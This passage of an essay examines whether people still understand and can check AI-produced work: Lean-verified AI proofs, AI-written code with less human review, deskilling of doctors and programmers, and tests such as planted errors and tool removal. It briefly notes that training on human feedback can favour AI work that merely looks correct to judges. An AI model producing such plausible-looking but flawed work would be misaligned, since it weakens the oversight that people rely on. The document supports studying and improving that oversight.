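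The chain can also end with another model. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says there is really no choice but to have a second copy of the company's model read the first copy's output. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who must answer without an AI's help. At least one person must be able to explain each important part, but nobody has to understand the whole. The developer must pause any release that depends on the work until the team closes any serious gap. The auditors don't expect anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, beyond what the field already knows. The rule is therefore no stricter for an AI laboratory than Hardwig's condition is for a physics team.

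### Certain without knowing why

Mathematicians can now be certain of a result that nobody understands. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking, and Lean is the most popular program for it.

Mathematicians first faced this problem with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They listed more than a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that every map must contain at least one. A computer then confirmed that none of these arrangements can occur in the smallest map that needs five colours, so no such map exists. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected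 in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole proof, and that accepting it meant relying on a kind of experiment. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005, which removed most of the remaining doubt about the theorem but didn't give a short reason why four colours are enough. People had devised the strategy, though, and other mathematicians could learn it.

A more recent case concerns the Fourier transform, which turns *N* samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies in it. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about *N* log *N* operations, and nobody knew whether that was the minimum. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that it isn't. The minimum in the standard theoretical model is about

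*N* √(log *N*)

as Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains. A signal with a million samples has a log *N* of roughly 20, and the square root of 20 is just under 4.5. Leaving aside constant factors, the number of operations falls from 20 million to 4.5 million.

Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the Lean proof on an Apple computer, which took about four hours. Lean accepted it, and rejected a version in which Ikesan had deliberately changed the square root to a cube root. A person can run this test without following the argument. A week later, no specialist had published a review of the mathematics, so people could be certain of the theorem before any outside expert had explained it.

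The argument can at least be learned from a 41-page paper. According to Maier, the faster method starts from a simpler transform and treats it as a chain of operators, each of which either leaves a value alone or flips its sign. When the method handles a large batch of inputs at once and shifts their signs in the right way, a polynomial predicts almost every result, and its degree grows only as the square root of the number of operators. A transform of *N* samples can be built from log *N* such operators, which presumably explains the square root of log *N*. A reader who sees this has begun to understand the theorem and can ask whether the same trick would work elsewhere.

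### Seventeen million lines

Readers of the Riemann proof have much less to go on. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they answered four questions:

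| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that statement and no other? | Two separate programs compared them |
| Is every step valid? | Several independent checkers went through the proof |

Only the first question requires someone who understands the mathematics, and that person needs to understand the statement rather than the 17 million lines. That question is still easy to neglect. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses OpenAI's October papers in a passage from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), quoted by TheHigherGeometer (2026). Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since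 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw the code might wrongly assume that the paper's main theorem had been checked.

Answering the last question requires independent checks, because proof checkers have faults too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that people found a number of bugs in Lean's core and in other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at looking for them. In response, Breitner wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

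With all four answers in place, there is no serious doubt that the hypothesis is true. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge may know more than anyone, because he guided Claude through months of work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt. Yet Alpöge said that Claude was far ahead by the end, and that he couldn't produce anything readable. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first gave the length of the written version as more than 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000. At 50 pages a day, 60,000 pages would take more than three years to read.

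### Is a proof that nobody understands finished?

Cutts (2026) writes in *AI is turning math into a science* that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one". They understood a proof because they had to find it themselves or follow it to check it. AI and Lean now find and check proofs, and mathematicians disagree about how much this matters.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs are special because a person can, in principle, go through one alone without trusting anybody. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That fairly describes someone who reads about the check in the news. It fits less well for the dozens of people who ran the check themselves, although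 they too have to trust their software.

"Empty" is too strong a word for the Riemann proof, because mathematicians had already proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", all of which now hold without the "if". An argument that people can understand is also worth little if it is wrong. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, another mathematician's 940-page, human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared, and within hours readers using AI had reported problems in it.

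The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. He accepts that such a proof is correct, but he sees solving a problem and verifying the solution as only the first two steps. Someone then has to explain the solution clearly, other mathematicians have to absorb it into their own work, and it eventually has to become part of the standard theory that students learn. AI can greatly speed up the first two steps, but Tao thinks the later ones depend on people, and he expects "proof indigestion" when results arrive faster than anyone can absorb them.

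OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, it describes its new manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

Understanding an AI's proof may be harder than understanding a human one. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares which earlier results AI and human proofs cite for propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The citations in separate AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in the human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to differ for propositions with more complex proofs. Euclid's geometry is very different from current research, and an unfamiliar proof can still be clear. But if research proofs show the same pattern, experts may be less able to predict where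 an AI's argument is going, and they rely heavily on such predictions when they read each other's work.

### Twice the code

Companies mostly judge code by whether it works. Software has no short statement, like the Riemann hypothesis, that everyone agrees is the thing to prove. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

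The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though it would probably have risen if the extra code had been much worse. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues, who also warn that such figures miss many defects and outages, and any growing difficulty in maintaining the code.

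The way people reviewed the changes altered much more:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. For every 100 pull requests before, 39 had a comment written by a person and 61 did not. Afterwards there were about 310, of which roughly 65 had such a comment and 245 did not. People were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number they didn't comment on had quadrupled.

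The study doesn't measure understanding. A reviewer can understand a change and approve it without comment, or comment on it without understanding it. Suppose one developer has thought through a new way of calculating customers' bills, and another has accepted the same code from an AI after seeing it pass its tests. Their pull requests look the same, and neither is reverted. The difference in their understanding appears when they have to update the code for new tax rules or explain to a customer why a bill went up.

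Code review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, a benefit that counting reversals doesn't measure. Even if an automated reviewer caught every defect that a person would have caught, fewer people on the team would be able to answer for the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more.

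Developers who do review changes often get their understanding from AI too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This can be a good way to learn, especially if the AI directs the reviewer to the right place in the code. One developer described going to the line an AI comment referred to and reaching a conclusion there. The same developer might instead just ask the AI more questions, and would then know the code mainly through the AI's account.

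### Feeling that one understands

People often can't tell when they don't understand something, which makes all this harder to manage. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

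Explanations of an AI's behaviour can produce the same illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik and colleagues showed people how much various factors had contributed to an AI's individual predictions, in one study of 40 people and another of 107. Participants thought they understood how the AI worked, but became less sure once the researchers tested their understanding.

People also misjudge work they have done with AI. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Someone who expects 17 right answers and has 13 believes at least four wrong answers are right. Participants who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately.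 The study measured how well people thought they had done, which is only indirect evidence of how well they thought they understood the problems.

A widely reported experiment on essay writing is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it looks. As Margondai and colleagues recount, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays, and 83% of those who used a language model couldn't accurately quote from what they had just written. But the sample was small, other researchers have published criticisms of the analysis, and a person can understand an argument without remembering its wording. The writers who used a language model also reported the least sense of ownership of their essays, so they seem to have noticed that something was missing.

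Well-written AI text may strengthen the illusion. Tao points out that human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful step or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. An AI can present the hard steps as smoothly as the routine ones, which makes the text easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao gives no experimental evidence for this, but it matches the 2002 study, in which zips seemed simple until people had to explain them. Because explaining exposed the illusion, the study is a good argument for Tao's expert talk and for comprehension audits.

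### When a reliable check is enough

People can meaningfully approve a formal proof without reading all of it. The Lean and Mathlib communities approved 17 million lines that no human had read through, and their approval means a great deal because they understood the statement being proved and had reliable ways to check everything else. This contradicts Bodkin and colleagues' claim that approving AI-written work without comprehension is meaningless.

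Some software can work like this too. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of customers by name, with a formal proof that it does so. If the only requirement is alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Someone has to notice that the output must also contain the same customers as the input. Once the requirement includes both conditions, the owner can use the program without reading any of it. If the owner later wants customers with the same name to stay in their original order, they can add that to the requirement and run the check again. The owner controls the result without understanding how the program works.

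They do need to understand the requirement and what it leaves out. A phone maker who read about the Fourier theorem might decide to replace the standard method in its phones. The theorem is true, but Maier explains that its model counts only arithmetic operations, not the time spent moving data and using memory, which is most of the running time on real devices. Even a perfect formal proof would not reveal this, because it doesn't address whether the new method would run faster on a phone.

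Often nobody can state every requirement in advance. A hospital manager can't fully define fair appointment rules, and much alignment research has no benchmark that settles whether an idea is good. People discover part of what they want by seeing why a proposal would produce a bad result, so they have to understand the proposal itself.

Understanding is also necessary when a check finds an error and there is no safe way to undo it. The crew of the *Palau* could see from the large triangles that their positions were wrong, but only someone who knew about magnetic deviation could correct them. A developer who doesn't understand a faulty change can often undo it, which is enough if the change broke a login page for ten minutes. But if the change has already exposed customers' private data, the team still has to work out what leaked and how.

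The company that doubled its output could therefore skip human review of many changes, if good tests cover them and developers can quickly reverse them. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes those are, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. Each of the other changes needs at least one person who understands it well enough to say what is wrong with it and has the authority to stop it.

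## What happens to a person's own skill when the coupling lasts?

A company that needs people who can say what is wrong with code also has to consider where they will get their practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the same problem for industrial plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator mostly watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

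Taking over from automation is harder than ordinary control because something has already gone wrong, and operators no longer get the practice that ordinary control gave them. Bainbridge gives the example of moving an industrial process to a new level. An experienced operator does it in a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. This sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a novice. The operator then has difficulty telling whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

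Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for that.

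Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* recounts how reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure helped disorient the pilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 in 1985, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet.

Better automation leaves people less practice. Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 scans a year and an AI takes over the easiest 95%, leaving 50 hard ones. If the AI improves and handles 99%, the doctor reads only the ten hardest. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training their human operators.

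People at an automated plant may not notice a decline in skill for years, because the first people to watch over it have usually run a plant by hand. The new system is, in Bainbridge's words, "riding on their skills", which their successors never had.

### Skill lost and skill never formed

*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability to do a task because a tool does it instead. The European Society for Organ Transplantation, in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, also warns of "never-skilling", which can happen when clinicians rely on AI before they have developed the core abilities of their job.

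Researchers can detect a lost skill by comparing how well people work without the tool now with how well they worked before they had it. To detect a skill that never formed, they need to compare people who learned with the tool to similar people who learned without it. Suppose a trainee's score rises from 20 to 50 in a year of working with AI, while similar trainees without AI reach 70. A before-and-after comparison would show the 30-point improvement but miss that the trainee is 20 points behind the others.

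### Tools that people can put aside

In an essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, sorts tools for thinking by whether they leave people more skilled once the tool is gone. He calls the abacus, the slide rule and the map *complementary*, because people who practise with them long enough can put them aside and use a mental copy. He calls the mechanical calculator, satellite navigation and machine learning *competitive*. These make people more capable while they use them, but someone who has to give one up is no better than when they started.

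The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, finds Krakauer's definitions imprecise and suggests that what matters is whether users can reproduce the tool's method in their own minds. An abacus user carries out each step by moving the beads, but a calculator multiplies 1,237 by 456 without showing a method the user could copy.

People can also end up with less skill than they had before they started using a tool. Someone who learned long multiplication at school and has used a calculator for 30 years may now be worse at it. But much depends on how people use the tool. A driver who studies the route on a satnav before setting off, then tries to drive it from memory, may learn the way.

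The abacus is a good test of Krakauer's idea because some people learn to calculate on an imaginary one. Talking while they calculate disrupts them less than it disrupts other people, but moving their hands disrupts them much more, as one would expect if they were moving imaginary beads.

Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuo-Spatial Format*, tested whether ordinary schoolchildren can learn this. They randomly assigned 204 children, aged five to seven at the start, at a charitable school in Vadodara, India, to either abacus training or extra conventional mathematics for three hours a week over three years. By the end, the abacus group was 0.60 standard deviations ahead in arithmetic (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.89), so its average child did better than about 73% of the other group. The differences on two standardised tests were smaller, at 0.24 and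 0.13.

The training didn't make the children better at reasoning or memory in general. Children who already had an above-average memory for positions in space got most of the benefit. The rest did about as well as children who got the extra conventional lessons.

A shorter trial was less successful. Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, in *A One-Year Classroom-Randomized Trial of Mental Abacus Instruction*, studied first- and second-graders at an American public school, where some classes spent three of their five weekly mathematics lessons on the abacus. After a year, these classes calculated no better than the others, though the older children showed hints of an advantage in understanding place value. Only 21% of the first-graders could accurately read a multi-digit number from an abacus.

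The American children may have been too young or had too little time, since the first year of abacus training is mostly about the physical device. The trials support Krakauer's idea that abacus users can keep the skill without the device, but in these trials that took years of lessons designed to make the device unnecessary. Both trials also compared the abacus with other lessons rather than with calculators, so they can't show how calculators affect arithmetic skill.

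Like a calculator, a language model carries out the steps of a calculation or a program for the user. It can also show every step, as an abacus does, but the user may only read them. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn from a display so good that they didn't have to think about what it showed. The same doubt applies to a very clear explanation from an AI.

### Endoscopists without their AI

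The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared roughly three months before the change with three months after:

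| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which means doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

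The study also suggests that a trial can exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in its comparison group use AI on other days. After AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with it and 22.4% of those examined without it. Comparing only these two rates would make AI appear to improve detection, but the doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had any AI. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance, so the study doesn't show that AI made the examinations worse overall.

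There are other possible reasons for the fall. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of the looking. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall was also much larger among the five female doctors (15.1 points) than among the 14 male doctors (2.9 points), and the men's fall could be chance.

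Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when the AI was off. Doctors would miss adenomas either way, but they can regain concentration much faster than the ability to recognise an adenoma.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre, which had AI in half of its examination rooms, for three years and compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without, matched for patients' characteristics. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better at it, even when they worked without the AI, and the others stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term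 learning and not deskilling*, describes this as reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and no beginners, and that the team included developers of the AI.

In February 2026, Henry and East pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the examinations without AI had found 31 invasive cancers, while those with AI had found only 16. They suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for the AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. That is plausible, but if the matching missed such differences, the study's own comparisons are weaker, because they depend on it.

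*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Even so, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The evidence so far doesn't establish that experienced doctors are losing their skills, but it does justify regularly measuring how they perform without AI.

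### Learning with the answer available

The evidence about learners is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. All of them knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each programmer used Trio for two short tasks, with or without an AI assistant that could write the code, and then took a quiz without AI.

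The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. They also finished about two minutes sooner, though this difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to work out what caused them.

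Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, typically scored 65% or more, while those who left most of the work to it scored below 40%. But people chose their own way of working, so the high scorers may simply have been more interested in learning. The experiment was also small and short, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it provides little evidence about what happens over a year in a job.

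Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger trial, which they describe in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three ways. Some had only their notes and textbooks, and some could also use a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others had a tutoring version, which teachers had supplied with solutions, common mistakes and suitable hints, along with instructions not to give away the answer. All of them then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had only notes and textbooks, the results were:

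| Help during practice | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No clear difference |

The students who did best in practice had therefore learned about as much as those who had no AI. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the tutoring version a great success and the plain chatbot a moderate one. The students who had used the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, which fits people's general tendency to overrate their own understanding.

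The tutoring version seems to have prevented the harm, but it's unclear from the trial which feature did so. The tutor gave hints instead of answers, and its prompts contained the correct solutions, whereas the plain chatbot often got the mathematics wrong. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, which would remove one disadvantage of the plain chatbot but also give students less reason to work through a problem themselves.

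AI doesn't always hold learners back. Okumura's reply cites a 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues in which trainees who began colonoscopy with AI detection scored better on quality measures in later examinations. The study looked back at existing records, so the trainees may have differed in other ways. But a marker that appears on the screen while a trainee is searching could work like an instructor pointing something out. The trainee still has to steer the camera, look at the spot and decide what it is, whereas the programmers with the lowest quiz scores had left nearly everything to the AI.

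### When losing a skill does no harm

People have always let tools replace some of their skills, and have often been better off for it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will make people forgetful. Perhaps it did, but it also let them use far more knowledge than anyone could memorise. Giardino's *Cognitive Artifacts* mentions a recent proposal that the brain reuses older circuits when people learn to read, write and do mathematics. On this view, adopting a tool reorganises a person's abilities, so listing only the losses is misleading.

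In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who operated through small incisions or with robots wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because surgeons can now deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

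This is one surgeon's recollection, but it is a fair point that keeping up a skill nobody will need takes time from learning something useful. In Chehade's example, though, surgeons replaced one of their own skills with another. A surgeon who works through a small incision still sees the bleeding and decides what to do about it. When an AI makes the diagnosis, the doctor may no longer be the one who recognises what is wrong.

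People can need a skill both to do the job when the tool is missing and to notice when the tool is wrong. Even if the tool is always available, they still need the skill for as long as the tool makes mistakes that nothing else would catch.

How much skill people need to check a result depends on the task. Suppose someone wants to multiply 1,237 by 456 on a calculator but types 12,370 by mistake. The display shows 5,640,720. Anyone who knows that 1,200 times 450 is 540,000 can see that this is about ten times too large, even if they have forgotten how to do long multiplication. Schools could therefore drop much of the practice in long multiplication without harm, as long as pupils still learn to estimate.

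Colonoscopy offers no such shortcut. When the AI misses an adenoma, nothing on the screen marks it. The doctor can find it only by searching the bowel as carefully as if there were no AI, which takes all of the original skill. Reviewing code is somewhere in between, since tests catch some faults, but only someone who could have written the program can see others.

The US Naval Academy cut back its teaching of navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary, but restored it in 2015, partly because of concern that an enemy could interfere with GPS. A position from the stars is much less precise than one from GPS, but it doesn't depend on satellites, so it can reveal a large error in the GPS position as well as replace it. Even a rough position would have shown the officers of the *Royal Majesty* that they were 17 miles off course.

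*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* describes how airlines routinely introduce faults during simulator training, so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand before they need these skills on a real flight. This training is expensive, and few other professions that now use AI have anything like it.

### Who will check the AI in 20 years?

Experienced people and beginners can get different things from the same AI. In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard says she uses AI all the time and worries about what it is doing to her students. She is confident that she knows how to do a doctor's job, but less confident that she can keep up with changing medical facts. AI supplies those facts, and her experience, which students don't yet have, helps her judge whether they fit the patient.

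Beginners usually build skill by doing simple work. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on expertise in medicine, says that when clinicians delegate tasks to automated systems, trainees lose opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation. The simple tasks are often the easiest to automate, and an employer may see no reason to pay a beginner to do them slowly. But those tasks also train the people who will later check the harder ones, as taking bearings trained the Navy's future plotters. An organisation that automates the simple tasks may unintentionally stop training people to check the harder ones.

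The effect would take years to appear. Suppose a firm has 180 senior engineers, of whom six retire each year. Half of its junior engineers become senior after eight years and the others leave, so it hires 12 juniors a year to keep the number of senior engineers steady. Then AI takes over most of the juniors' work, and the firm hires only four a year. For eight years the number of senior engineers stays at 180, and the firm saves money. After that, it gains two senior engineers a year and loses six. Ten years later it has 140, and restoring the old rate of hiring wouldn't raise the number of new senior engineers for another eight years.

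A firm that stops training beginners can still hire senior engineers from its competitors, but not if they all stop too. Each firm that cuts junior jobs saves the whole cost of training and bears only part of the later shortage, so the profession could run short of experienced people even if every firm is well managed.

There is some evidence that junior jobs are already disappearing. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from the American payroll company ADP. After generative AI spread, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to it, relative to less exposed ones and allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work, rather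 than to help them do it.

This is the pattern one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, but the payroll records can't prove that it was. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which may have affected young programmers more than others. The records also don't show what work the remaining juniors do. A firm could keep all its junior staff and still not train them to check an AI's answers if they only pass those answers on, while another could hire fewer people and train them better, perhaps with an AI tutor.

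Some employers may expect that by the time today's beginners would have become experts, AI will be so reliable that nobody needs to check it. Given how fast AI has improved, they may be right about many tasks. But a firm that stops training engineers and later needs them will have to wait years for new ones, whereas training engineers it turns out not to need wastes some salaries. On tasks without a good automatic test, judging whether the AI is reliable enough to leave unchecked also takes the skill the firm has stopped teaching.

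## How can one test where judgment lies, and which designs keep it with people?

An engineer who has judged an AI's code can leave the same record as one who has merely approved it. Telling them apart usually requires interfering with the work by removing the AI, planting a mistake in its output, or replacing the person or the model. Comparing the AI's suggestions with the person's final decisions also helps.

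### Take the tool away

In a removal test, people do their usual task without the AI, and the tester compares them with similar people who never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes such a test, in which 168 people answered reading comprehension problems, about half of them with an AI. Everyone did the last three problems without it. Those who had worked with the AI solved 76% of these, compared with 89% for the others. They also skipped more, so part of the gap may come from giving up sooner rather than reading less well.

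To learn about judgment, the tester should have people check work without the AI as well as produce it. A programmer who couldn't write a payment system unaided may still be able to find the fault in one. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use the term *verification capacity* for the ability to detect a particular kind of error without the automated checker. In their mathematical model, an organisation invests less in this ability when its checker improves, because human skill then prevents fewer errors. Their numerical example compares the shares of errors that two organisations detect:

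| Organisation's checker | While the checker works | When it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures rest on assumed values, so they can't be used to predict what a real organisation would detect. They do show that the organisation with the better record can be less prepared, and that only a removal test would reveal this.

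Someone who passes a test without the AI could have judged its work, but may still have approved it unread. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (Ayodele, Obayiuwana et al., 2026) proposes assessing students separately on working alone, working with AI, and managing the switch between the two. It calls it "fluent incompetence" when a student produces good work with AI but can't perform without it. Failing the test doesn't prove that the AI made the judgments, either. A hospital manager may do badly without the AI because it did the arithmetic, even though the manager decided what counted as fair.

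### Plant errors and count the catches

In a planted-error test, the tester adds known errors to AI output and gives it to people who don't know which items are wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 55% of the errors when the planted rating was off by four points and 29% when it was off by two.

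The tester needs both figures, because someone who objects to everything will catch every error. Gan and Gan recommend signal detection theory, which combines the two into a single measure of how well a person tells right from wrong:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0. The experts' score is −0.15 − (−1.28), or about 1.1. A reviewer who caught 60% of errors but objected to 20% of correct outputs would also score about 1.1, which means they catch more errors only because they object more readily.

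False alarms also take up a lot of time when errors are rare. If 2% of an AI's 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer with the experts' rates will catch about 9 of the 20 errors and object to 98 correct outputs.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to study how 36 people supervised a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, visibly broken, or faulty in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent ones and still felt highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, and some saw such evidence and misread it.

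People seem to be more alert just after something has gone wrong. Participants resolved the silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a test that plants many errors close together will make people look more vigilant than they normally are.

A more serious weakness is that testers can only plant errors they can think of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI makes mistakes unlike human ones, and that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges. A model's real errors may therefore be harder to see than planted ones. A useful complement is the proposal in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that companies record the defects in AI-made research, how serious they were, and whether anyone found them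 during review or only later. These records would cover real errors, but not those that nobody has found yet.

The test also needs many errors to be precise. If someone catches 10 out of 20, their long-run catch rate could plausibly be between about 27% and 73%.

### Swap the person or the model

A swap test asks whose replacement changes the outcome more. Take an example with invented numbers. Anna uses model X to help decide which of 100 grant applications to fund. Ben does the same job, and another model, Y, is available. Working alone, Anna and Ben would disagree about 30 of the applications, and so would the two models. The tester compares each pair's decisions with those that Anna first made with model X:

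| Pair | Decisions that differ (invented) |
|---|---|
| Anna with model X, a second time | 5 |
| Ben with model X | 9 |
| Anna with model Y | 27 |

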